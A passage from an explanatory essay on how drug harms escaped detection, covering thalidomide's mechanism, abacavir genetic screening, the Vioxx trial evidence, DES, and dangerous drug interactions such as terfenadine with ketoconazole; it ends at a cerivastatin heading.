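The drug reached American patients despite her refusal. Merrell had distributed over 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors in what it called a clinical testing programme. Nearly 20,000 patients took them, including several hundred pregnant women, and at least 17 American children were born with thalidomide injuries.

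### The sensitive period

Researchers worked out when thalidomide does its damage by interviewing parents and doctors about the dates on which mothers took it. Vargesson gives the sensitive period as days 20 to 36 after fertilisation, when the limbs and organs are forming. Exposure early in this period caused the most severe injuries, while exposure near the end damaged fingers, eyes or ears. The dose hardly mattered. A single 50 mg tablet at the wrong time may have been enough to cause defects in up to half of pregnancies. (Vargesson does not conclude that the drug is safe at other times, because early exposure can cause miscarriage and late exposure damages the brains of fetal rats.)

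So thalidomide's harm was common among the people it threatened. At a rate of one in two, ten pregnancies exposed during those 17 days would have had a 99.9% chance of producing at least one affected child. Deliberately running such an experiment on women would have been unethical, which is why the absence of animal tests mattered so much.

Including some pregnant women in the tests would not necessarily have been enough either. The sensitive period runs from day 34 to day 50, counting from the last menstrual period. That is about 6% of a pregnancy, so a woman who took one tablet on a random day would probably have missed it. This may help to explain why several hundred pregnant patients in the American programme had only 17 known affected children. Morning sickness, however, often lasts from about week four to week twelve on the same count, which covers the whole sensitive period. By promoting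 the drug for morning sickness, its sellers made women more likely to take it during those days.

### How thalidomide damages an embryo

In 2010, Ito and colleagues showed that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon. Cereblon is part of a ubiquitin ligase, a group of proteins that tags other proteins for the cell to destroy. When thalidomide binds to cereblon, it changes which proteins cereblon can hold, so the cell destroys proteins it would otherwise have kept.

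Donovan, An and colleagues (2018, *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*) tried to find out which of these proteins might matter for limbs. They treated human embryonic stem cells for five hours with thalidomide or one of two close relatives, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, then measured the levels of about 10,000 proteins. Only SALL4 fell significantly with all three drugs.

SALL4 switches other genes on and off while the embryo develops. People who inherit one defective copy of its gene can have missing thumbs, shortened arms and defects of the eyes, ears and heart, and doctors have mistaken some of them for thalidomide victims. Nobody has been found with two defective copies, and mouse embryos without any working copy die early. An embryo therefore seems able to survive losing some of its SALL4 but is harmed by the loss, which fits what thalidomide does.

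Donovan and colleagues then checked that the cells were destroying SALL4 through cereblon. The RNA that carries the instructions for SALL4 increased, so the cells had not stopped making it. When the researchers deleted the cereblon gene, thalidomide no longer reduced SALL4. After they exposed cells to pomalidomide for eight hours and washed it out, SALL4 took about two days to return to near its earlier level. One dose could therefore deprive an embryo of SALL4 for more than a day, which would help explain how one tablet could do so much harm.

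The same experiments suggest why mice and rats tolerate the drug. At position 388 in its chain of amino acids, human cereblon has valine, whereas the mouse and rat versions have isoleucine, a bulkier amino acid that interferes with the binding of new targets. Donovan and colleagues put human cereblon into mouse cells. Thalidomide then caused the cells to destroy several other proteins, but not mouse SALL4. Human cells didn't destroy mouse SALL4 either, until the researchers changed five of its amino acids to match the human version. So a mouse has two separate protections, and giving it human cereblon removes only one.

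*Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4* (Belair, Lu and colleagues, 2020) provided stronger evidence that losing SALL4 has consequences. The researchers worked at Celgene, which sold all three drugs. Thalidomide stopped human stem cells from developing properly into the kind of tissue from which limbs grow. Cells with a single change in SALL4 that prevented its destruction developed normally despite thalidomide, but retinoic acid, which also deforms limbs, still disrupted them.

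### What remains disputed about species

Cell cultures cannot show limb defects, and Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape say that proof of SALL4's role requires a mouse with human versions of both cereblon and SALL4. If thalidomide deformed that mouse's limbs, the case for SALL4 would be very strong. Mice with humanised cereblon alone have more miscarriages on thalidomide and related drugs but no limb defects, as expected if the mouse version of either protein is enough to protect the limbs.

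Chickens and zebrafish are harder to explain. Both have isoleucine at position 388, yet thalidomide has caused wing and fin defects in them. Donovan and colleagues suggest that the dose may be responsible, since experimenters used 400 micromolar and the concentration in human blood is unlikely to exceed 10. At the higher concentration, the drug might be acting on other proteins. That is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it. Vargesson gives more weight to damage to blood vessels. A chemical relative of thalidomide destroyed immature vessels in chick embryos within an hour, before cells began dying in the limbs. He thinks several mechanisms probably work together.

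Even the list of resistant animals is uncertain. Kowalski, Caldas-Garcia and colleagues note in *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* (2021) that the original studies of bush babies and pigs had samples of only four. Some hamster strains are sensitive although hamsters are rodents, and pomalidomide causes skeletal malformations in rats although thalidomide does not deform their limbs. Mice, however, are clearly more resistant than people. They have received 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight without developing the typical malformations, while 0.5 mg per kilogram can cause them in humans.

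### Could anyone have known?

Grünenthal maintains that it tested thalidomide by the standards of the time. Scientists in the 1950s knew that drugs could cross the placenta and harm a fetus, although the company's defenders have argued that they did not. Besides Kelsey's work on quinine, Norman Gregg had shown in 1941 that rubella in pregnancy could damage a baby's eyes, and doctors had reported in 1952 that aminopterin, a cancer drug, could cause malformations. Researchers may have underestimated how often such harm occurred.

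Other companies' practice is less clear. Prasanna reports in *The thalidomide scandal* that the makers of meprobamate, a tranquilliser from earlier in the 1950s, had tested it in pregnant rats. This undermines any suggestion that nobody had thought of such a test, though one example does not establish an industry standard.

It is much less certain that the test would have worked. Companies routinely used rats and mice, and a rat given thalidomide in pregnancy would probably have had pups with normal limbs, though its litter might have been smaller. Vargesson says that early exposure causes miscarriage in rats, and *Safety and Toxicity*, a teaching page, argues that small litters could have served as a warning because rats tend to reabsorb defective embryos. But litters can shrink for many reasons, especially when the mother receives a very large dose. A cautious company would have repeated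 the test in another species, but one already advertising the drug as harmless might have attributed the small litters to the mothers being unwell.

Tests on pregnant rabbits would have shown the harm more clearly. In 1962 George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the drug's British distributor, gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits and found deformed offspring. Later studies found limb defects in several kinds of monkey. But by then researchers knew what to look for, and a company choosing a test animal in 1956 would have had no particular reason to prefer rabbits to rats.

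Grünenthal could not have counted on a standard rodent test to reveal the limb defects, but it had no grounds for telling pregnant women that the drug was safe, and could have said that it didn't know. Doctors were reporting nerve damage, however, well before the withdrawal. Vargesson regards it as unsettled when Grünenthal learned of the birth defects, and the criminal trial of its officials, from 1968 to 1970, ended without a finding of guilt.

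Governments tightened their drug laws afterwards, and developers now test in more than one species, but choosing the right species is still a problem. Belair and colleagues describe a test on mouse stem cells as the gold standard for detecting harm to embryos in the laboratory, but the test responds to thalidomide only above 400 micromolar, at least 40 times the usual peak concentration in patients' blood.

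### Abacavir and a gene that trials did not look for

Doctors can ask about pregnancy, but a trial can also include too few people with a characteristic that nobody has identified. Abacavir, an HIV drug, causes a severe allergic reaction in some patients during the first six weeks of treatment, with fever, rash, vomiting or trouble breathing. The symptoms go away when the patient stops taking the drug, but restarting it can be fatal. Doctors diagnosed the reaction in 5 to 8% of patients and could not tell beforehand who was at risk.

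In 2002 two research groups linked the reaction to HLA-B*5701, a variant of an immune-system gene. HLA proteins hold fragments of other proteins on the surface of cells, where immune cells inspect them. In this variant, abacavir fits into the groove that holds the fragments and changes the groove's shape, so the immune system can respond to the patient's own cells as though they were foreign.

_HLA-B*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir_ (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) tested whether screening would prevent the reaction. The researchers enrolled 1,956 patients at 265 centres in 19 countries and randomly assigned them to two groups. In one group, they tested patients for the variant first and withheld abacavir from carriers. In the other, all eligible patients could receive abacavir, and the researchers tested their stored blood afterwards. Neither the patients nor their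 doctors knew who was in which group.

The main difficulty was diagnosing the reaction, because fever and rash are common in people with HIV. In earlier blinded trials, doctors had diagnosed an abacavir reaction in 2 to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir. Six to ten weeks after each suspected reaction, Mallal and colleagues therefore put a patch containing the drug on the patient's skin and looked for a local immune response.

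| | Screened first | Not screened first |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction diagnosed by a doctor | 3.4% of 803 | 7.8% of 847 |
| Reaction confirmed by patch test | 0% of 802 | 2.7% of 842 |

Screening eliminated the confirmed reactions. By the rule of three, their true rate among screened patients was probably below 1 in 270. Screening also kept some people from a drug they could have taken, because only about 48% of carriers who received abacavir had a confirmed reaction. Screening entered clinical guidelines in 2008, according to *HLA-B\*57:01 screening and hypersensitivity reaction to abacavir* (Mounzer, Hsu and colleagues, 2019).

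In the trial, 84% of the patients who took abacavir were white, and the variant is much rarer in some other groups. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* gives a frequency of 4 to 7.9% in white people and at most 0.28% in Black people. One study with 78 Black participants concluded that the variant was a poor predictor of the reaction in them. But when nearly all the diagnoses of the reaction in a group are mistaken, even a perfect genetic test will seem to miss most cases. A later study confirmed the reactions with patch tests and, according to *Parsing interindividual drug variability*, found the variant in every confirmed case among both Black and white Americans.

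At these frequencies, a trial could easily have missed the problem. Suppose a company had tested abacavir on 1,500 people from a population in which 0.28% carry the variant. About four of them would have been carriers. Two would have had a true reaction, while 30 or more others would have been mistakenly diagnosed with one. The company could reasonably have concluded that the drug did not cause the reaction. If it had then sold the drug in Europe, about 1 patient in 37 would have been injured.

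## Rofecoxib (Vioxx) and harms tied to long exposure

A drug trial can enrol the right patients and still end before the harm appears. Under guideline E1, only 100 people need to take a new drug for a year before approval, although patients with a chronic disease may take it for decades. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, probably raised the risk of heart attacks within months. Merck maintained that the risk rose only after 18 months of use, which would make the drug a standard example of late harm, but the evidence for that delay is weak. Signs of the risk had existed for more than four years when Merck withdrew the drug.

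### How rofecoxib spares the stomach and may promote clotting

Aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen are painkillers called non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs). They block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme that cells use to make chemical messengers called prostaglandins. The enzyme has two main forms. COX-1 is active all the time in most tissues and helps maintain the stomach's protective lining. Cells make COX-2 mainly in response to inflammation, and its products cause pain and swelling. These drugs block both forms, so they relieve pain but can also cause ulcers and bleeding. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Fendrick and Greenberg, 2009) reports serious complications of the stomach and gut in up to 4% of patients on prescription doses. A drug that blocked only COX-2 ought to relieve pain equally well and do less damage to the stomach.

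The same enzymes help control clotting. COX-1 makes thromboxane, which causes platelets to clump together and blood vessels to narrow. COX-2 makes most of the body's prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects. Older NSAIDs reduce both substances, but rofecoxib reduces only prostacyclin, which may make clotting more likely.

This mechanism does not settle when the harm should begin. Patients lose prostacyclin as soon as they start the drug, which suggests an early effect. But in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) point out that the imbalance might also promote the slow build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. They say that nobody knew how these effects related to the heart attacks that patients had.

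### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

In eight trials before approval, with 5,435 osteoarthritis patients, the rates of clotting events were similar on rofecoxib, placebo and older NSAIDs. Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to find out whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The rofecoxib dose was twice the maximum recommended for long-term use. About half as many patients had serious stomach and gut complications on rofecoxib as on naproxen.

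The published paper also counted 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. If the two drugs had been equally safe, a split that uneven would have occurred by chance in fewer than 1 trial in 100. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or both. The investigators favoured the second explanation, which was reasonable because naproxen blocks COX-1 and so reduces thromboxane, much as aspirin does.

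For rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, which is more than aspirin does. Later evidence also weighed against the idea that naproxen protected the heart. Epidemiologists at the FDA and Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care organisation, reported in 2005 that serious heart disease was slightly more common in people taking naproxen than in people who had stopped taking NSAIDs. Fendrick and Greenberg judged naproxen's effect on the heart to be about neutral.

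The published paper also left out heart attacks in three more patients on rofecoxib. Including them raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0, as CMAJ reported. Merck replied that the three attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. But the trial kept counting stomach complications for about a month after it stopped counting heart attacks, which favoured rofecoxib on both measures. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had known about the three attacks since 2001, but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them. A memo that emerged in November 2005 changed their minds, and they published a formal expression of concern.

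In 2000, nobody could be sure how much of the difference was due to rofecoxib. A placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks could have answered the question. El-Malah and colleagues say that Merck dismissed unfavourable observational studies as flawed and insisted on randomised trials, but never started one for this purpose. They also say that the FDA did not require one. In April 2002 the FDA had Merck add a heart warning to the label.

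### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The answer came from the APPROVe trial, which Merck hoped would show that rofecoxib prevented polyps in the bowel, some of which turn into cancer. Bresalier and colleagues enrolled 2,586 people who had had such polyps removed. They randomly assigned 1,287 to take 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to take a placebo, both for three years. Committees that did not know which treatment each person was taking reviewed every possible clotting event, including heart attacks, strokes and clots in the limbs or lungs.

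Forty-six patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had confirmed events. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Heart attacks accounted for much of the difference, with 21 on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten patients died in each group. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004.

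Naproxen could not explain this result, because the comparison group took a placebo. The patients were also at fairly low risk. The trial excluded anyone who had suffered a heart attack in the previous year or a stroke in the previous two years.

### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

Bresalier and colleagues reported that the groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months and then diverged. The rofecoxib group had 22 events in the first half of the trial and 24 in the second, while the placebo group had 20 and then 6. If each group's rate had been constant throughout, the same totals would have been spread as follows.

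| Period | Rofecoxib, observed | Rofecoxib, expected | Placebo, observed | Placebo, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 21 | 6 | 12 |

The rofecoxib group had nearly as many early events as a constant risk would produce. The apparent delay comes mostly from the placebo group, which had unusually many events early on and unusually few later. Since a placebo would not start protecting the heart after 18 months, chance probably explains part of this pattern, and the departure of less healthy patients from the trial may explain some of the rest. The early figures are also compatible with a doubling of risk from the first day, since the confidence interval for the relative risk over the first 18 months is 0.64 to 2.15.

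The authors nevertheless had a statistical test that seemed to confirm the delay. They had analysed the trial with a Cox model, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups who have not yet had an event are having one. The model assumes that the ratio of these rates stays constant. To test the assumption, a statistician lets the ratio vary with time t:

ratio = e^(a + b × g(t))

The ratio is constant if b is zero and changes over time if b is clearly different from zero. The result depends on g(t), the scale on which the statistician measures time. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of time counts equally, so the step from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as the step from month 18 to month 36. On a linear scale, the later step counts 18 times as much.

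According to the paper, the test used the logarithm of time, but the analysts had used linear time. The Pharma Letter reported P values of 0.01 with linear time and 0.07 with the logarithm. The test specified in the paper therefore did not show, at the usual threshold of 0.05, that the ratio changed. In June 2006 the journal published a correction and deleted the abstract's statement that early event rates were similar. Merck said that it had found the error itself and that the trial's overall results were unaffected. The finding of a doubled risk was unaffected because it did not depend on this test.

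A P value of 0.07 doesn't show whether the ratio changed or stayed constant, so some reporters read too much into the correction. CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*, for example, said the correction revealed that the risk was elevated throughout treatment. The journal's statistical consultant concluded only that the data did not establish the safety of taking rofecoxib for less than 18 months, according to NEJM Clinician (2006).

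### Patients who stopped taking the drug

Another reason to doubt the early figures is that Bresalier and colleagues counted events only while patients were taking their tablets and for 14 days afterwards. By the end, 32% of the rofecoxib group had stopped early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. Twenty-five patients stopped rofecoxib because of high blood pressure, compared with seven on placebo. High blood pressure makes a heart attack more likely, so the original analysis stopped counting events in some of the rofecoxib patients most at risk. It would not have included a heart attack that one of them had a month after stopping.

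The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps counting every patient in their assigned group. When Merck released such data in 2006, the cardiologist Steven Nissen wrote that the curves began to diverge within four to six months, according to HealthDay. The early difference was not statistically significant.

John Baron and colleagues tried to follow every participant for at least a year after treatment ended, and obtained this later information on heart attacks and strokes for 84% of them. Their final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown causes, and found 59 cases on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo. The hazard ratio (the ratio of event rates in the Cox model) was 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) and did not change much over time. These totals are not comparable with the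 46 and 26 events of 2005, which used a broader definition of clotting. On the 2008 definition, the earlier counts were 34 and 18. Baron and colleagues judged the data compatible with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after treatment, but they warned, as quoted by MDedge, that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the increase began and ended.

Merck argued that short-term use was safe, which NHPR's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) describes as a key part of the company's defence against thousands of lawsuits. Merck kept to that position after the journal corrected the study. Researchers in Oxford later concluded that the risk rose from the start of treatment, according to Patient Care Online.

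Other studies differ on when the risk begins but give little support to an 18-month delay. In the Kaiser Permanente study, patients on a standard dose who developed serious heart disease had been taking rofecoxib for an average of 113 days. A study of older patients found a raised risk only in the first 90 days, while a British study found it only after three months of continuous use. The risk therefore most likely begins within the first few months.

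If so, the length of APPROVe mattered less than it seemed to. The trial detected the harm because it had a placebo group and about 6,400 patient-years of observation. Following 6,400 people for one year would have been about as likely to detect it.

### When the evidence was available

In November 2004 Merck's chief executive told a US Senate committee that the combined randomised trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between rofecoxib and placebo until the APPROVe trial. In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues tested this claim by pooling all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones, with 20,152 participants in total (Medical Xpress, 2009). They calculated the combined result as it would have stood on successive dates, counting deaths from any cause together with clotting events.

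| Data available by | Relative risk on rofecoxib | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | below 0.001 |

A signal in the placebo trials barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. Checking accumulating data repeatedly raises the chance of crossing that threshold by luck, but by April 2002 the evidence was firmer. VIGOR's results, which Merck had by the spring of 2000, were an earlier but ambiguous warning. In response to them, APPROVe's organisers changed the trial's rules in May 2000 to let patients take low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts.

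Merck called the pooled analysis flawed. MDedge notes that all of its authors were or had been consultants for people suing the company, which is a good reason to look closely at their choices. Part of the disagreement arises because Ross and colleagues used events as the trial doctors reported them, whereas Merck relied on events that a committee had confirmed. Confirmation removes mistaken diagnoses but leaves fewer events to analyse. In APPROVe, doctors reported serious clotting events in 77 patients on rofecoxib and 44 on placebo. The committees discarded about 40% of these cases, and the ratio between the groups hardly changed. Across a set of smaller trials, losing that share of events could easily make a significant difference non-significant.

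Merck ran trials of rofecoxib in the hope that it would prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The trials continued to follow patients who had stopped taking the drug, so their data could include deaths that a count limited to the treatment period would miss (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008). In April 2001 Merck's internal analysis of two of the trials showed significantly more deaths on rofecoxib than on placebo. The published papers gave the numbers of deaths without a statistical test and described the drug as "well tolerated". In *Reporting bias in medical research*, McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010) summarise Psaty and Kronmal's findings and say that Merck neither disclosed the analysis to the FDA nor published it in a timely fashion.

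Judging by the trial results, rofecoxib therefore had a latent defect at its launch in May 1999, although Ross and colleagues say that some concern about the heart had already come up during its development. By the middle of 2001 the defect was no longer latent. Merck had one trial with a large excess of heart attacks, two others with an excess of deaths, and a pool of placebo trials that also suggested harm. In 2007 it agreed to pay 4.85 billion dollars to settle the American lawsuits, without admitting fault.

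### What routine medical records could have shown

Doctors can report suspected side effects to a regulator, but they rarely suspect a painkiller when a 74-year-old has a heart attack. Researchers can use medical records to look for a link even if no one suspected it at the time. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) asked how soon records from British general practices would have revealed the harm.

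They identified 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure between 1999 and 2004. They matched these patients with 10,745 other users of similar age and the same sex at the same practices, and compared how many in each group were taking rofecoxib at the time. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped more than six months earlier. Using only the data available after each year on the market, they found a significant association after three years, with an estimated increase of 46% (interval 18% to 81%). The estimate after two years was similar, at 48%, but there were fewer cases and the interval was wider, from a 5% reduction to a 132% increase.

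A second method, case-crossover analysis, produced a result sooner. It compares each patient with themselves at different times, which cancels out differences between people, such as smoking or a family history of heart disease. Moslemzadeh and colleagues checked whether patients were more likely to be on rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. The association was significant after two years, with a relative risk of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25).

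That figure is probably too high. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use of a drug inflates this kind of estimate, because patients become more likely to be taking it in any later period, whether or not it harms them. Use of a new drug normally rises in its first two years, and the estimate fell to 1.83 when they included all five years. However, they cite Danish researchers who found a signal after only a year and a half, using a related method that corrects for such trends.

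All these researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine. Without that knowledge, a regulator in 2001 would have had to screen many combinations of drugs and illnesses, and would have found many false alarms. But VIGOR had already linked rofecoxib to heart attacks, so anyone with suitable records could have checked that combination. The British results suggest that this check would have given a reasonably clear answer by the middle of 2002.

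### How many people rofecoxib harmed

Epidemiologists from the FDA and Kaiser Permanente estimated that rofecoxib caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. This range includes nonfatal cases, though people sometimes misquote it as a number of deaths. The researchers noted that about 44% of such cases nationally are fatal, and applying that share gives roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths.

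They started from 106.7 million American prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. They then assumed that standard doses doubled the risk of a heart attack, as in APPROVe, and that high doses multiplied it by five, as in VIGOR. Their own study of Californian patients had found smaller increases, by a factor of 1.23 for standard doses and 3.0 for high doses, compared with people who had stopped taking NSAIDs. Those figures would reduce the total by about two thirds, to between 31,000 and 50,000 cases. They are uncertain too, because only 68 of the study's 8,143 cases were taking rofecoxib, 10 of them at a high dose. The evidence therefore supports an estimate of tens of thousands of American cases, but probably not a more precise one.

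Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a much larger figure of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. It comes from multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. The true number is probably far lower, because the patients in APPROVe took rofecoxib for about two and a half years on average, and many of the 80 million took it for weeks or months.

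### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, is a much clearer case of delayed harm. From the 1940s doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston described eight patients aged 15 to 22 with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that is very rare in women so young. They compared each patient with four women born at about the same time in the same hospital. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the 32 other mothers had. Later that year the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

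A longer trial that followed only the patients would not have revealed the cancers linked to DES, because they appeared in the patients' daughters. Researchers would have had to follow the daughters past puberty, since they looked healthy until then. They would also have needed a very large number of daughters, because only about 1 in 1,000 of those exposed develops the cancer. If a trial had given DES to 800 women, they would have had about 400 daughters, and researchers would probably have found no cases even after 20 years.

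Herbst needed only eight patients to recognise the harm from DES, and the makers of natalizumab needed only two to recognise the harm from their drug, because each drug caused a disease that was otherwise very rare. DES shows that a harm can be almost impossible to find in advance but fairly easy to recognise once it appears. By then, however, doctors had been prescribing DES for a quarter of a century.

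Doctors had less reason to prescribe DES than they thought. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a placebo-controlled trial in about 1,600 pregnant women, which found that DES did not prevent miscarriage. The trial could not have revealed the cancers, but doctors who stopped prescribing DES because of its results would have spared the daughters born afterwards.

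## Drug interactions and the number of untested combinations

Many patients take several drugs at once, and a drug that is safe by itself can be dangerous when taken with another. A company can test a new drug with only a few others before release, so doctors and patients try most combinations for the first time in ordinary use.

### How one drug raises the level of another

The body gets rid of most drugs by changing them chemically. Much of this happens in the liver, where a family of enzymes called cytochrome P450, or CYP, carries out a large share of the reactions. With regular doses, a drug's level in the blood settles where the body removes it as fast as the patient takes it. If a second drug blocks the enzyme responsible, the first drug builds up. A patient who follows the instructions on the packet may then have as much of the drug in their blood as someone who has taken an overdose.

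Some drugs are much more vulnerable to interactions than others. A patient's exposure to a drug (its concentration in the blood, added up over time) equals the dose divided by the clearance, a measure of how quickly the body removes the drug. Suppose one enzyme accounts for a fraction f of the clearance and a second drug blocks that enzyme completely. Clearance falls to 1 − f of its old value, so exposure rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Exposure doubles if the enzyme accounts for half the clearance, rises tenfold if it accounts for 90%, and rises a hundredfold if it accounts for 99%.

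### Terfenadine and ketoconazole

Terfenadine, sold in the United States as Seldane, was a popular non-drowsy allergy drug in the 1980s. An enzyme called CYP3A4 normally converts nearly all of the terfenadine into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy, before the drug reaches the general circulation.

Terfenadine itself can disturb the heart by blocking hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart muscle cells as they reset after each beat. The cells then take longer to reset, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram. The heart may go into torsades de pointes, a fast abnormal rhythm that can cause fainting or death. According to *New Insights into Ion Channels*, terfenadine blocks half the hERG current at 31 to 300 nanomolar, while fexofenadine must be more than 100 times as concentrated to do the same.

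Ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down terfenadine. *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* recounts that doctors at the National Naval Medical Center in Maryland recognised the first case of the resulting abnormal heart rhythm in autumn 1989. A 39-year-old woman was taking the recommended dose of terfenadine and an antibiotic for sinusitis. NEJM Clinician (1990) reports that after eight days she began taking ketoconazole for a yeast infection, and about three days later she started to faint. The FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* notes that she had decided to take the ketoconazole herself, and gives her corrected QT interval as 655 milliseconds. The usual upper limit for women is about 460 milliseconds.

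One case could have been a coincidence, so Peter Honig and colleagues tested the combination on six healthy volunteers, who took terfenadine for a week and then added ketoconazole, both at ordinary doses. NEJM Clinician (1993) reports that all six then had measurable terfenadine in their blood and a longer QT interval. Four had to stop the ketoconazole within a week because of the changes in their electrocardiograms.

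Six people were enough to reveal the problem because the combination affected everyone who took it. A trial of 30,000 people on terfenadine alone could have missed it, since a normal dose lengthens the QT interval by only about 6 milliseconds. Animal tests were little help either. *Beyond Body Weight* points out that laboratory animals also clear terfenadine efficiently and that companies had no routine animal test for QT lengthening at the time, although regulators have since introduced one.

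Doctors later found that other things could have the same effect as ketoconazole. A label warning quoted in the trade publication Pink Sheet also covered erythromycin, serious liver disease and overdoses as small as 360 mg, which is three days' supply. Many allergy sufferers were likely to receive erythromycin, because it was one of the most widely prescribed antibiotics in America and doctors often used it for nose and throat infections. Grapefruit juice can also block the enzyme.

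Terfenadine left the American market in 1998, more than eight years after the first recognised case. By then the FDA had approved a safer alternative, according to *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*. The alternative was fexofenadine, which the body makes from terfenadine.

### Sorivudine and fluorouracil

Sorivudine went on sale in Japan in 1993 to treat shingles, a painful rash that is common in people with weakened immune systems, including many cancer patients. Some of these patients were taking tegafur or similar drugs, which the body converts into the cancer drug fluorouracil. The combination killed 18 people within about 40 days, according to *Molecular Toxicological Mechanism of the Lethal Interactions of the New Antiviral Drug* (Watabe, Ogura and Nishiyama, 2002). Other published counts are 15 and 16.

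The enzyme in this case was dihydropyrimidine dehydrogenase (DPD), which breaks down fluorouracil. Gut bacteria convert some sorivudine into bromovinyluracil, which disables DPD, though sorivudine itself does not. *Suicidal inactivation of human dihydropyrimidine dehydrogenase* (Ogura, Nishiyama and colleagues, 1998) describes how DPD starts to process bromovinyluracil as it would fluorouracil, forming a product that binds to the enzyme permanently. Fluorouracil then accumulates and destroys the bone marrow. When Watabe and others gave rats sorivudine and tegafur together, fluorouracil rose to extreme levels in all of them.

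This defect had already appeared before sorivudine went on sale, when three trial patients who were also taking tegafur died. Deaths among cancer patients might look like the result of cancer or its treatment, which could explain why nobody stopped the approval. But all three had taken the same combination, so it should have been tested, and the rat experiment could have been done before the drug was sold.

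People can also inherit a shortage of DPD, which puts them at risk from fluorouracil alone. Targeted Oncology's *FDA Updates Safety Labels for Capecitabine, 5-FU* (February 2026) reported that the FDA had strengthened its warnings about this risk.

### Mibefradil

Roche's mibefradil (Posicor), a drug for high blood pressure and angina, blocks both CYP3A4 and another major enzyme, CYP2D6, as Roche knew before release. When the drug reached American pharmacies in August 1997, its label described the effect on enzymes and named three drugs that patients should not take with it, according to the FDA (1998). By the following June the list had grown to 26, and Roche withdrew mibefradil after ten months on sale.

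The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 3 to approve mibefradil, but the Media Awareness Project's *Heart Drug Pulled From World Market* says they argued mainly about strange electrical patterns and slow heart rates in some trial patients. It also mentions 400 reports of problems after release, including 24 deaths, which nobody had shown to be caused by the drug. Sweden refused to allow the drug onto its market in mid-1997, the Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR* reports.

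Withdrawing mibefradil created a new danger. The drug takes about a week to leave the body, and sometimes two, so patients who switched to another heart drug could have both in their blood even though no doctor had prescribed them together. *FDA withdraws channel blocker* (1998) describes four patients who went into shock within 12 hours of switching, one of whom died.

A growing list of drugs to avoid with mibefradil is an awkward safeguard because doctors have to remember the list, know everything the patient takes and notice when either changes. Mibefradil was also one of many drugs for high blood pressure, so patients gained little for the extra risk.

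### Cerivastatin and warnings that doctors did not follow

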